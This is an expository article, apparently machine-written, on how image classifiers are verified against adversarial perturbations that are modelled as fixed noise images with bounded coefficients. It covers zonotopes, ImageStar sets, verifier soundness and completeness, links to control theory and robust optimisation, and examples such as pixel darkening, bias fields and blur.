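# Adversarial perturbations as weighted sums of fixed noise images with bounded coefficients

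## Image classifiers, adversarial perturbations and robustness guarantees

An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input of a machine-learning system that makes the system give a wrong answer, although a person would hardly notice the change or would not care about it. Researchers have studied such changes mostly on images, where a faint pattern of noise can turn a correct label into a wrong one. Studying them precisely requires defining which changes are possible. One way is to fix a few noise images in advance, multiply each by a coefficient, and add them to the original image. The coefficients are unknown, but each has a lower and an upper bound, and all the allowed values together define a set of possible images. Researchers who verify neural networks call this an unknown bounded adversarial attack, and they try to determine whether a network keeps its answer for every image in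 the set.

### Pictures as vectors, classifiers as functions

A digital picture is a list of numbers. A grey picture has one brightness value per pixel, commonly a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and a colour picture has three, for red, green and blue. A picture with height $h$, width $w$ and $c$ colour channels is therefore a vector of $n = h \cdot w \cdot c$ values, or a point in $n$-dimensional space. A handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset, which is grey and 28 by 28 pixels, has $n = 784$, and a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has $n = 150{,}528$. Many programs divide all values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1, which is why perturbation sizes often appear as fractions such as 4/255.

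A classifier is a function $f$ that takes such a vector and returns $m$ scores, one for each class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. How firmly the answer stands depends on the score margin, the lead of that class over its closest rival. If $y$ is the label of the original image $x_0$, the margin at any other image $x$ is

$$M(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{i \neq y} f_i(x).$$

Suppose the scores of $x_0$ are 4.1 for "cat", 3.6 for "dog" and −2.0 for "lorry". The margin is then 0.5. A changed picture keeps the label "cat" as long as $M(x)$ stays above zero and loses it once $M(x)$ falls below. This turns a question about labels into a question about the sign of a number, and verification papers lean on it heavily. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, for instance, attach an extra layer to the network that computes the lead of class $y$ over each of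 the other classes, so that the task becomes to show that none of these outputs is negative. (A tie counts as safe under this convention.)

Most of these classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which are chains of simple functions called layers. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights across the picture. At each position, it computes a weighted sum of the values under the grid and adds a constant. A ReLU layer replaces every negative value with zero, and a max-pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each small block.

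### What an attacker may change

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines adversarial examples as inputs designed to make a machine-learning system err. This definition doesn't limit the attacker's control over the input. An attacker with full control could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, and the classifier would be right to change its answer. Any claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, the claim is either impossible or trivial to refute.

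The attacker may want any wrong label or a particular one, as when the author of a malicious program wants it classified as harmless. The attacker's knowledge can range from full access to the network's weights (the white-box setting) to the results of a limited number of queries. This knowledge hardly matters for verification, because a proof that covers every permitted image holds however much the attacker knows. The set of permitted changes still has to be specified.

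The usual choice is a norm ball, which contains all images within a fixed distance $\epsilon$ of the original. Two distances dominate the literature. The $\ell_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, so the ball is

$$\{x : \max_j |x_j - x_{0,j}| \le \epsilon\},$$

where $x_{0,j}$ stands for the $j$-th pixel value of $x_0$. The $\ell_2$ distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between two points, and its ball is

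$$\Big\{x : \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j (x_j - x_{0,j})^2} \le \epsilon\Big\}.$$

With an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 4/255, each value may move up or down by up to four of the 255 brightness steps, independently of the others. An $\ell_2$ ball allows a large change to one pixel if the rest change little. Both assume that a small enough change cannot alter what the picture shows, so the classifier's answer should not change either. Carlini and colleagues consider norm balls a highly limited description of real threats. They still defend using them because they are precisely defined, and they expect a network that fails inside a norm ball to fail under more realistic conditions too.

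Even small perturbations, within a radius of 4/255, considerably reduce the accuracy of classifiers trained for robustness. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports results for several such classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. One of them labels 79.1% of the photographs correctly without an attack and 53.1% under attack within that radius.

### Searching for a bad input, or proving that there is none

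The 53.1% comes from AutoAttack, a collection of several attacks, which *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes as the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark for adversarial robustness. An attack is a search for a bad input. A typical attack starts at or near the original picture and repeatedly makes small changes to the pixel values in whichever direction shrinks the score margin, while staying within the permitted set.

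Anyone can confirm a successful attack by running the network on the picture and seeing the wrong label. A failed attack doesn't prove that the network is robust, because a better search might have succeeded. Random trials are even weaker evidence of robustness. For a system that fails once in a billion cases, Carlini and colleagues put the chance that a million random trials find a failure at just under 0.1%.

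Verification aims at a proof that the permitted set $D$ contains no bad input at all, in other words that

$$M(x) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } x \in D.$$

Because $D$ contains infinitely many images, a verifier cannot test them one by one and must compute with the whole set. The reachable set consists of all outputs that the network can produce from inputs in $D$. In *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars*, Tran, Bak and colleagues (2020) construct it layer by layer, using the set of outputs from each layer as the input set for the next, up to the class scores. If class $y$ has the highest score at every point of the reachable set, no attack within $D$ can succeed.

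Exact reachable sets are hard to compute. Verifying neural networks is NP-complete, and the worst-case running time of every known exact method grows very rapidly with the size of the network. Many tools therefore compute an over-approximation, which *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) defines as a set that contains the whole reachable set and possibly more. If this larger set passes the test, the reachable set does too, but a failure is inconclusive because the points that cause it may be outputs that the network never produces.

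For example, suppose two intermediate values $a$ and $b$ both equal the same unknown number between 0 and 1, and the margin is $0.5 + a - b$. The margin is then always 0.5. A verifier that tracks only the separate ranges of $a$ and $b$ does not use the fact that they are equal, so it computes a margin between −0.5 and 1.5 and cannot rule out a change of label.

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property and complete if it certifies every true one. A verifier that is both always settles the question, given enough time. Soundness or completeness alone is easy to achieve. A program that answers "unknown" to everything is sound. Szász and colleagues remark that an attack becomes a complete verifier of sorts if it answers "robust" whenever its search finds no counterexample. It then certifies every robust network, but may well certify others too. Over-approximation gives soundness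 without completeness. *FAME* (2026) describes a "don't know" state, in which the property holds but the bounds are too loose to prove it. To resolve such cases, many complete verifiers use branch and bound. They split the problem into smaller pieces, on which the over-approximation is tighter, and continue until they have a proof for every piece or a counterexample in one of them.

A verifier can run out of time before it reaches an answer. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for α,β-CROWN, the winning verifier, on 10,000 test pictures for each of six networks trained for provable robustness. One of these networks correctly labels 85.37% of the pictures in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. For 60.28% of the pictures, the verifier proved that no $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of radius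 2/255 changes the correct label. For another 14.33%, it reached its limit of 1,000 seconds without an answer. The true share of robust pictures therefore lies between 60.28% and 74.61%. The contest also includes VGG16, a far larger network with 138 million parameters, and tests it with perturbations that range from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values.

A proof also depends on the correctness of the software that produces it. The contest organisers can easily check a claimed counterexample by running the network on it. No such simple check exists for a claim of robustness, and the organisers name machine-checkable proofs as a longer-term goal. In 2026, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers listed as incorrect or as lacking its counterexample, including α,β-CROWN, which gave one.

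Szász and colleagues point out that even a carefully programmed verifier can be wrong about a deployed network, because it analyses the network as an exact mathematical function, while the deployed network runs in floating-point arithmetic. For example, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ comes to 0 in single precision and to 1 in double. They built networks whose behaviour depends on such details, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on these networks. A robustness guarantee therefore applies to the running program only as far as the program agrees with the mathematical function.

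### Networks that label every pixel

A semantic segmentation network assigns a class to each pixel of a picture, such as road, pavement or pedestrian in a street scene. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) describes the network's output as an array of $h \times w \times L$ scores, where $L$ is the number of classes, and each pixel receives the class with the highest of its $L$ scores. In effect, the network is $h \cdot w$ classifiers with the same input picture, each with its own score margin. *Benchmark* (Pal, Lee and Johnson) provides test problems for verifiers of such networks, built from the M2NIST dataset, whose pictures show several handwritten digits on 64 by 84 pixels and so need 5,376 labels each. A perturbation can change some of these labels without changing others, so the verifier has to produce a separate result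 for each pixel.

### Noise images with unknown, bounded coefficients

Norm balls limit the size of a perturbation but not its pattern. Real disturbances often have a known pattern and an unknown strength. When a camera photographs a road sign, for example, an exposure error may make the whole picture lighter or darker by the same amount, and low sun from one side may add gradual shading from left to right. Both patterns are known in advance, and although their exact strengths are not, each strength can be bounded by a range.

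The threat model puts exactly this into symbols. Let $v_1, \dots, v_r$ be fixed noise images of the same size as the original $x_0$, and let $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_r$ be their coefficients. The permitted pictures are all those of the form

$$x = x_0 + \lambda_1 v_1 + \dots + \lambda_r v_r, \qquad \underline{\lambda}_i \le \lambda_i \le \overline{\lambda}_i \ \text{ for each } i,$$

where $\underline{\lambda}_i$ and $\overline{\lambda}_i$ are the lower and the upper bound on the $i$-th coefficient. Hashemi and colleagues state the model in this form, and Pal and colleagues use the name "unknown-bounded adversarial attack" for it. "Unknown" refers to the verifier's side: its proof has to hold for every combination of coefficients within the bounds, whether an opponent picks the combination or the weather does.

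For the road sign, $v_1$ is 1 at every pixel, and $v_2$ rises evenly from −1 at the left edge to +1 at the right edge. Let $\lambda_1$ lie between −20 and 20 brightness steps and $\lambda_2$ between −10 and 10. If $\lambda_1 = 15$ and $\lambda_2 = -10$, the left edge becomes 25 steps lighter, the middle 15 and the right edge 5. No pixel can change by more than 30 steps, so an $\ell_\infty$ ball of that radius contains all these images, but it also contains a vast number of speckled images that no change in lighting would produce. The two coefficients determine the whole perturbation, regardless of the number of pixels. The verifier must show that the sign keeps its label for every pair of values in the two ranges.

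## How noise images and bounded coefficients define the feasible set

A picture of two by two pixels is small enough to show the whole geometry of the model. Let its brightness values, read row by row, be

$$x_0 = (120,\ 80,\ 60,\ 100),$$

so that 120 and 60 form the left column and 80 and 100 the right. The noise image $v_1 = (1, 1, 1, 1)$ makes every pixel lighter by the same amount, and its coefficient $\lambda_1$ lies between −10 and 10. The noise image $v_2 = (1, -1, 1, -1)$ makes the left column lighter and the right column darker, and its coefficient $\lambda_2$ lies between −5 and 5. Every permitted picture then has the form

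$$x = (120 + \lambda_1 + \lambda_2,\ \ 80 + \lambda_1 - \lambda_2,\ \ 60 + \lambda_1 + \lambda_2,\ \ 100 + \lambda_1 - \lambda_2).$$

### From a box of coefficients to a set of images

The coefficient box $B$ is the set of all coefficient vectors $\lambda = (\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_r)$ that respect every bound. In the example, it is a rectangle, 20 units wide and 10 high. Now write each noise image as a column of $n$ numbers and place the columns side by side in a matrix $V$ with $n$ rows and $r$ columns. The feasible set is

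$$D = \{x_0 + V\lambda : \lambda \in B\}.$$

Multiplication by $V$ maps the box linearly into the space of images, and adding $x_0$ shifts the result without changing its shape. Applying a linear map to a box produces a shape called a zonotope, which can also be built one noise image at a time. Sweeping the original image along $v_1$ over the range of $\lambda_1$ traces a line segment. Sweeping that segment along $v_2$ traces a parallelogram, and each further noise image sweeps the whole shape along one more direction.

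It often helps to measure each coefficient from the middle of its range. Let $m_i$ be the midpoint of the $i$-th range and $\rho_i$ half its width. The centre of the feasible set is $c = x_0 + m_1 v_1 + \dots + m_r v_r$, and every feasible image equals

$$c + \zeta_1 \rho_1 v_1 + \dots + \zeta_r \rho_r v_r, \qquad -1 \le \zeta_i \le 1.$$

Reversing the sign of every $\zeta_i$ gives the image at the same distance on the opposite side of $c$, so every zonotope is symmetric about its centre. In the example, both ranges are symmetric around zero, so the centre is the original image.

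### How far each pixel can move

The coefficients vary independently, so a pixel reaches its highest value when every term in its sum is as large as possible. The range of the $j$-th pixel is therefore

$$c_j - \sum_i \rho_i |v_{i,j}| \ \le\ x_j\ \le\ c_j + \sum_i \rho_i |v_{i,j}|,$$

where $v_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th value of the $i$-th noise image. In the example the sum is $10 + 5 = 15$ for every pixel. The first pixel runs from 105 to 135, the second from 65 to 95, the third from 45 to 75 and the fourth from 85 to 115.

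Each pixel can reach its own limits, but not every combination of changes within those limits is feasible. Both pixels in the left column always change by the same amount, $p = \lambda_1 + \lambda_2$, and both pixels in the right column by $q = \lambda_1 - \lambda_2$. Solving for the coefficients gives $\lambda_1 = (p+q)/2$ and $\lambda_2 = (p-q)/2$. An image is feasible only if its changes follow this column pattern and satisfy $|p + q| \le 20$ and $|p - q| \le 10$.

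The image (135, 80, 60, 100) raises only the first pixel, by 15. This breaks the pattern, and no coefficients of any size could produce it, because the third pixel would have to rise by 15 as well. The image (135, 80, 75, 100) follows the pattern, but it requires both coefficients to be 7.5, and $\lambda_2$ may not exceed 5. Within the bounds, the left column can rise by 15 only if $\lambda_1 = 10$ and $\lambda_2 = 5$, which also raises the right column by 5.

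The formula for a pixel's range works for any weighted sum of pixels. If $a$ is the vector of weights, the sum $a \cdot x$ runs over

$$a \cdot c \ \pm\ \sum_i \rho_i\, |a \cdot v_i|.$$

The vector $a = (1, 0, -1, 0)$ gives the difference between the two left pixels. Both $a \cdot v_1$ and $a \cdot v_2$ are zero, so the difference is 60 in every feasible image. A verifier that kept only the four separate pixel ranges would have to allow any difference from 30 to 90.

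### Dimension and corners

If every coefficient range has some width, the dimension of the feasible set equals the rank of $V$, which is the size of the largest group of noise images in which none is a weighted sum of the others. The rank is at most $r$. The example has rank 2, so its feasible set is a flat parallelogram in four-dimensional space. Because $v_1$ and $v_2$ are at right angles, this parallelogram is a rectangle with sides of 40 and 20. Its four-dimensional volume is zero, so changing the four pixels independently at random would practically never produce a point in it. The difference in dimension is much greater for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, where two noise images span a two-dimensional set in a space of 150,528 dimensions.

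The dimension can also be as high as the number of pixel values. The general formula of Pal and colleagues has one coefficient for each pixel of a grayscale image. If each noise image changes only its own pixel, $V$ has full rank, and the feasible set is itself a box in which the pixel values vary independently.

A coefficient box has $2^r$ corners, and every corner of the feasible set comes from at least one of them. In the example there are four:

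| $\lambda_1$ | $\lambda_2$ | Image |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | (135, 85, 75, 105) |
| 10 | −5 | (125, 95, 65, 115) |
| −10 | 5 | (115, 65, 55, 85) |
| −10 | −5 | (105, 75, 45, 95) |

Ten independent noise images give 1,024 corners, and thirty give more than a billion. Even where a program could run the network on all of them, this would not settle whether the network is robust. A linear function takes its lowest value over a zonotope at a corner, but a neural network is not linear. Suppose that the score margin in the example is

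$$M = \big|\,|\lambda_1| - 5\,\big| - 1.$$

A small ReLU network can compute this function from the picture, since $\lambda_1$ is the average brightness minus 90. The margin is 4 at the original image and at all four corners, but it drops to −1 when the whole picture becomes lighter or darker by 5.

### Noise images that overlap

The count of $2^r$ corners assumes linearly independent noise images. Suppose a third image, $v_3 = (1, 0, 1, 0)$, lightens only the left column and has a coefficient between −4 and 4. It equals half the sum of $v_1$ and $v_2$, so the rank stays at 2 and the feasible set stays in the same plane. The set grows because the left pixels can now change by up to 19 instead of 15. Its outline is now a hexagon whose corners come from six of the eight corners of the coefficient box. The other two, (10, 5, −4) and (−10, −5, 4), map to points inside the hexagon. In general,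 $r$ noise images that lie in one plane, with no two of them parallel, produce a polygon with $2r$ corners.

Different coefficient vectors can now produce the same image. For example, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 2) both make the left column lighter by 2 and leave the right column unchanged. A proof that covers the whole coefficient box still covers every image in the feasible set. But coefficients drawn evenly from the box no longer give images spread evenly over that set, because some images come from more coefficient vectors than others.

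Parallel noise images are simpler to handle. If $v_3$ were (2, 2, 2, 2), parallel to $v_1$, with a coefficient between −1 and 1, we could drop it and let $\lambda_1$ range from −12 to 12 without changing the set of images.

### Valid pixel values and star sets

So far, no feasible image in the example has left the scale from 0 to 255. If the first pixel is 250 instead of 120, the largest coefficients would raise it to 265, which no picture file can store. Keeping it at or below 255 requires

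$$250 + \lambda_1 + \lambda_2 \le 255, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \lambda_1 + \lambda_2 \le 5.$$

Separate ranges for $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ cannot express this condition, because lowering the upper bound on $\lambda_1$ would exclude the valid choice $\lambda_1 = 10$, $\lambda_2 = -5$, and lowering the upper bound on $\lambda_2$ would exclude the valid choice $\lambda_1 = 0$, $\lambda_2 = 5$. The condition removes a triangle covering a quarter of the coefficient box and leaves a trapezium. This trapezium has no centre of symmetry, so the set of valid images isn't a zonotope.

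A star set allows for such cuts. It consists of a centre plus weighted generators, like a zonotope, but the weights may satisfy any linear constraints, including ones that tie several weights together. Tran and colleagues adapted this representation to pictures under the name ImageStar. An ImageStar is a triple $\langle c, V, P \rangle$. The anchor image $c$ is the starting point, $V = \{v_1, \dots, v_m\}$ is a set of generator images of the same size, and the predicate $P$ is a condition that a coefficient vector $\alpha$ either meets or fails. The ImageStar represents the images

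$$\{c + \alpha_1 v_1 + \dots + \alpha_m v_m : P(\alpha) \text{ is true}\}.$$

Tran and colleagues restrict the predicate to a list of linear inequalities, $C\alpha \le d$, where the matrix $C$ has one row per inequality. Their generator images are the noise images of the threat model, and when the ImageStar describes the input to the network, $\alpha$ is the coefficient vector $\lambda$. In the example with the bright pixel, the predicate reads

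$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} \lambda_1 \\ \lambda_2 \end{pmatrix} \le \begin{pmatrix} 10 \\ 10 \\ 5 \\ 5 \\ 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The top four rows form the coefficient box, and the last row sets the pixel limit. An ImageStar with only box rows is an ordinary zonotope. The simplest case in the paper by Tran and colleagues is a 4 × 4 greyscale image in which one pixel may change by up to 2 in either direction. It needs one generator image, which is 1 at that pixel and 0 elsewhere, and one coefficient between −2 and 2.

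Pixel ranges are harder to compute with general linear constraints than with a box, where the range is the short sum given above. Finding the highest or lowest value of a pixel under general linear constraints requires solving a linear program, which means maximising or minimising a linear function under linear inequalities. At 0.01 seconds per program, Tran and colleagues estimate that this would take about ten hours for an array of 224 by 224 by 32 values, a size found inside large networks. Their software therefore first makes a quick estimate using only the separate range of each coefficient, and solves linear programs only where this estimate is not enough to answer a relevant question.

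In the example, the quick estimate puts the third pixel between 45 and 75, but its exact upper limit is 65. The third pixel changes by $\lambda_1 + \lambda_2$, just like the bright pixel above it, so the bright pixel's limit also restricts the third pixel, even though the third pixel is far from white. The second and fourth pixels keep their full ranges.

A verifier can treat pixels that leave the scale in other ways, which amount to different threat models. It may ignore the limit and examine the whole coefficient box, as in the definition by Hashemi and colleagues, which bounds only the coefficients. A proof for the whole box is still sound for the valid images, but an apparent counterexample may contain a pixel of 265. A real camera is more likely to clip, recording every brightness above 255 as 255. With both coefficients at their maximum, the clipped picture is (255, 85, 75, 105). Its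 left pixels differ by 180, whereas they differ by 190 in every image of the star set, so the clipped picture lies outside the set. A guarantee for overexposed pictures has to include the clipping explicitly, for example by computing $255 - \mathrm{ReLU}(255 - x_j)$ for each pixel in an extra layer in front of the network.

### Coefficient ranges that leave out zero

A coefficient range need not include zero. If every range does, the feasible set contains the original image, and widening the ranges only adds images around it. Suppose instead that the camera in the first version of the example always overexposes by at least 5 steps, so that $\lambda_1$ lies between 5 and 10. The original image is then no longer feasible. We can write $\lambda_1 = 5 + \mu$, with $\mu$ between 0 and 5. The set now starts from the lighter picture (125, 85, 65, 105), and $\mu$ measures the further change.

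A guarantee for this set covers images near an already perturbed image. This is appropriate if the disturbance is always present, but it does not show that the classifier withstands every overexposure up to 10 steps, because the proof excludes overexposures below 5 steps.

Some published test problems use coefficient ranges that exclude zero. Pal and colleagues darken all pixels above a brightness threshold with a coefficient between $1 - \Delta_\epsilon$ and 1, where 1 means one full brightness step. This range excludes zero when $\Delta_\epsilon < 1$. If $\Delta_\epsilon = 0.1$, for example, every image in the set has those pixels darkened by at least nine tenths of a step.

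Tran and colleagues used a far narrower range. They attacked photographs of bell peppers with DeepFool, which searches for a small change that alters the label. Their only noise image was the difference between the attacked and the original photograph, so a coefficient of 0 gives the original and a coefficient of 1 gives the successful attack. They let the coefficient range from a chosen level $l$ to at most $l + 2 \times 10^{-7}$. For one photograph and the network VGG19, their exact method proved that the label stays "bell pepper" when $l$ is 0.5, 0.8, 0.95 or 0.97. When $l$ is 0.98, the network is not robust, and the method found a counterexample that VGG19 labelled "strawberry".

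The four successful proofs together cover less than a millionth of the path from the original to the attacked photograph, so they do not rule out a wrong label at 60 or 96 per cent. Certifying the whole path up to 97 per cent would require a coefficient range of 0 to 0.97, almost five million times as wide as the widest that Tran and colleagues tested. They name the size of the input set as the most important factor in how verifiers perform on real-world networks, which helps explain why they kept the set so small.

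Excluding zero also affects what a verifier must show about each pixel's label. Hashemi and colleagues compare the label the network gives a pixel in each feasible image with the label it gives that pixel in the original image. They call a pixel robust if the two agree for every feasible image, non-robust if they differ for every feasible image, and unknown if they agree for some and differ for others. Non-robust pixels can appear only when the original lies outside the feasible set, because the original agrees with itself. In that case, a verifier must show that the label matches the original's, since it could be constant throughout the set and still differ from the original's.

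If the noise images are linearly dependent, the original image can be feasible even when a coefficient's range excludes zero. In the example with three noise images, the coefficients (1, 1, −2) make the noise cancel, so the original remains feasible even if $\lambda_1$ must be at least 1. The original is feasible if and only if some vector in the coefficient box satisfies $V\lambda = 0$.

### Unknown but bounded quantities in control theory

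Engineers were working with unknown but bounded quantities decades before anyone verified image classifiers. In *Recursive state estimation: Unknown but bounded errors and system inputs*, Schweppe (1968) considered how to track an object whose movements follow known linear equations, with an unknown input and imperfect measurements. He assumed only limits on the magnitude or energy of the input and the measurement errors, whereas the usual approach treats them as random and computes a most likely position. His motivating case was an evasive target, whose pilot has good reason not to move randomly.

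Without probabilities, an estimate of the target's position is a set of possible positions. Schweppe noted that the smallest such set is usually impractical to calculate, and he derived an algorithm that updates an ellipsoid guaranteed to contain the true state. In neural network verification, such an ellipsoid is called an over-approximation. Witsenhausen (1968), in *Sets of possible states of linear systems given perturbed observations*, likewise defined the set of all states compatible with the observations when every disturbance lies in a known bounded, convex set. Schweppe's paper appeared in February 1968 and Witsenhausen's in October, but Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971) name Witsenhausen as the first to take the approach, presumably because of earlier work.

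Bertsekas and Rhodes compared two ways of bounding the unknowns. An energy constraint limits their combined size over the whole period, so a large disturbance at one moment leaves less room for disturbances at other moments. The set of possible states is then exactly an ellipsoid, and its centre follows the same equations as the Kalman filter, the standard estimator for linear systems with random noise. Instantaneous constraints limit each unknown separately at each moment, which they considered far more natural in practice. The resulting set generally isn't an ellipsoid and can't be described by a finite list of numbers, so they computed an ellipsoid that contains it.

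The coefficient box belongs to the second kind, since each coefficient has its own bounds and a large value of one does not restrict the others. The image problem is easier in that a box and a matrix describe the input set exactly, but harder because the set must then pass through a nonlinear network. Unlike a tracking system, the verifier also receives no measurements that would narrow the set.

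In a companion paper, Bertsekas and Rhodes related "unknown but bounded" state estimation to reachability, which there meant the problem of steering a system into a target set despite disturbances. Neural network verification now uses both terms. The shared wording is probably not a coincidence, because NNV, the software in which Tran and colleagues implemented ImageStars, also verifies control systems that contain neural networks.

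### The same weighted sum in robust optimisation

Robust optimisation deals with decisions that must remain acceptable when the data behind them are uncertain. *Robust Convex Optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 1998) gives the example of a structure of thin bars, designed by computer to support a given load as stiffly as possible. When a stray force one tenth as large as that load is applied elsewhere, the structure's compliance, a measure of how far it gives way, is more than 3,000 times the design value. A design that takes such forces into account from the start is only 0.24 per cent more compliant under the main load, and the stray forces barely affect it.

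Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's model of uncertain data has the same form as the set of perturbed images. For a linear program, the data table equals a nominal table plus a weighted sum of fixed tables, and the constraints must hold for every permitted choice of weights. The nominal table corresponds to the original image, and the fixed tables to the noise images. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski also allow "flat" uncertainty sets, which arise when some of the data satisfy exact equations, like the left pixels in the example, which always differ by 60.

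The difference lies in the bounds on the weights. In their basic case, the sum of the squared weights may not exceed 1, so the weights fill a ball instead of a box and the data fill an ellipsoid instead of a zonotope. Applied to the two-by-two picture, with each coefficient divided by its largest value, this condition becomes

$$\left(\frac{\lambda_1}{10}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\lambda_2}{5}\right)^2 \le 1.$$

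Each coefficient can still reach its own limit, but the two cannot do so together. The first pixel therefore moves by at most $\sqrt{10^2 + 5^2} \approx 11.2$ steps, compared with 15 for the box. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski prefer ellipsoids partly because they are convenient to compute with and partly because many random errors are unlikely to all take their worst values at once. Their framework also covers separate intervals, as intersections of several ellipsoidal sets. But an attacker who chooses the coefficients deliberately can push them all to their limits at once, so the box is the safer assumption against such an attacker.

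The worst case of a linear constraint has an explicit formula, which uses a sum of absolute values for the box and the square root of a sum of squares for the ellipsoid. The designer can put this formula into the optimisation problem and solve the problem with standard methods. A neural network's score margin is not a linear function of the image, so no such formula gives its lowest value over the feasible set.

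## Where the noise images and the coefficient ranges come from

A proof that a network is robust covers only the images that the chosen noise images and coefficient ranges allow. Published constructions vary from a handful of darkened pixels to sets of images that a second neural network has learned to produce from photographs.

### Darkening selected pixels

The plainest construction has one noise image per pixel. Tran and colleagues used it on MNIST for what they call a brightening attack, although it darkens the picture. They select every pixel whose value $x_{0,i}$ is at least a threshold $d$ and let its new value lie anywhere between 0 and $\delta x_{0,i}$, independently of the other selected pixels. The noise image $v_i$ is then −1 at the selected pixel and 0 elsewhere, and its coefficient satisfies

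$$(1-\delta)\,x_{0,i} \ \le\ \lambda_i\ \le\ x_{0,i}.$$

With $d = 250$ and $\delta = 0.01$, a pixel of 255 ends up between 0 and 2.55. MNIST digits are white on black, so the attack turns the brightest pixels in the strokes nearly black. Over 100 test pictures, it affected an average of 15 of the 784 pixels at a threshold of 250 and 25 at a threshold of 240. Tran and colleagues varied $\delta$ from 0.005 to 0.015, but this changes only the width of the ranges. Every selected pixel still turns almost black, so a small $\delta$ does not mean a weak attack.

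A picture file stores whole numbers, so at $\delta = 0.01$ each selected pixel can only be 0, 1 or 2. Fifteen such pixels still give $3^{15}$ possible pictures, more than 14 million.

The same set can be described with other noise images and ranges. For example, if $v_i$ has the value $-x_{0,i}$ at the selected pixel instead of −1, every coefficient ranges from $1-\delta$ to 1. Multiplying a noise image by a positive number and dividing its coefficient range by the same number leaves the feasible set unchanged, so a range can only be interpreted together with its noise image.

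For colour photographs, Hashemi and colleagues pick $r'$ pixels at random among those whose red, green and blue values all exceed 150. Each noise image darkens one channel of one pixel, which gives $r = 3r'$ coefficients, or 60 for 20 pixels. The upper bound of each coefficient's range sets the channel to zero, and the lower bound darkens it only partly. Since the channels vary independently, a white pixel may also turn blue or yellow. The closest physical counterpart is a sensor with a few failing pixels, though a real sensor would not fail only where the picture is bright. A guarantee for one random selection of pixels doesn't apply to another selection of the same size.

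Pal and colleagues instead tie all the pixels above their threshold of 150 together in a single noise image $v$, which is −1 at those pixels and 0 elsewhere. To see the shape of this set, write the coefficient, which lies between $1-\Delta_\epsilon$ and 1, as $1 - \Delta_\epsilon + t\Delta_\epsilon$ with $t$ between 0 and 1. Every feasible image is then

$$x = (1-t)\,p + t\,q, \qquad p = x_0 + (1-\Delta_\epsilon)\,v, \quad q = x_0 + v,$$

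which is a point on the straight line segment from $p$ to $q$. If $k$ pixels are bright, the segment has length $\Delta_\epsilon\sqrt{k}$. Separate coefficients for the $k$ pixels, each with the same range, would give a $k$-dimensional cube with this segment as its diagonal.

The set represents a very faint, uniform dimming of the highlights. When $\Delta_\epsilon$ is below 1, only $q$ has whole-number pixel values, so it is the only image in the segment that an ordinary picture file can store, and running the network once is enough to check it. The other images matter only if the network receives brightness on a finer scale.

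### Shading, scanner faults and blur

Physical disturbances usually affect many pixels at once, in a smooth pattern. In magnetic resonance imaging, for instance, imperfections in the equipment make the brightness drift slowly across the scan. Engineers call this drift a bias field. Henriksen and Lomuscio (2023), in *Robust Training of Neural Networks against Bias Field Perturbations*, describe it by polynomials in the pixel's position, and use the same polynomials for changes of lighting in ordinary photographs. In a picture of height $h$ and width $w$, the basic patterns are

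$$b^{t,g}_{i,j} = \left(\frac{i}{h}\right)^{t}\left(\frac{j}{w}\right)^{g},$$

where $i$ is the row, $j$ the column, and $t$ and $g$ run from 0 to the chosen order. A bias field can multiply the picture, add to it, or do both. Written as a change to the original, the result is

$$x = x_0 + \sum_{t,g} \alpha_{t,g}\,(x_0 \odot b^{t,g}) + \sum_{t,g} \beta_{t,g}\, b^{t,g},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two images pixel by pixel. An order of three gives 16 patterns, each of which appears once as a multiplier and once as an addition, so there are 32 coefficients. At order zero, the added pattern is 1 everywhere and changes the brightness, while the multiplying term is the original picture itself and changes the contrast.

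The multiplying terms need noise images that depend on the picture. Raising the contrast of the two-by-two picture by a tenth turns (120, 80, 60, 100) into (132, 88, 66, 110), so the difference between the left pixels grows from 60 to 66. A noise image that adds the same amount to both pixels would leave the difference at 60. The product $x_0 \odot b^{t,g}$ still fits the threat model exactly, because a verifier checks one picture at a time and $x_0$ is then a constant. The verifier has to recompute the product for each picture but can reuse the added patterns.

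Henriksen and Lomuscio let each coefficient differ from a starting value by less than a fixed amount. This allows much larger changes to some pixels than to others, because all 16 added patterns equal 1 in the bottom right corner and all but one are close to 0 in the top left. If every $\beta_{t,g}$ lies between −1 and 1, the bottom right pixel can change by up to 16 steps, and the top left pixel of a large picture by little more than one. Measuring positions from the middle of the picture would treat the four corners alike. The definition of the bias field comes from *Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers* (2021), which applies it to networks for photographs and for magnetic resonance scans.

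Blur also depends on the picture. Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, treat camera shake as a convolution, the same operation as in a convolutional layer. For a slight diagonal shake, each pixel's new value is the average of the pixel and two diagonal neighbours. Their coefficient $\lambda$ runs from 0 for no blur to 1 for full blur, and the weights change linearly in between:

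$$x = x_0 + \lambda\,(x_0 * A), \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & \tfrac13 \\ 0 & -\tfrac23 & 0 \\ \tfrac13 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

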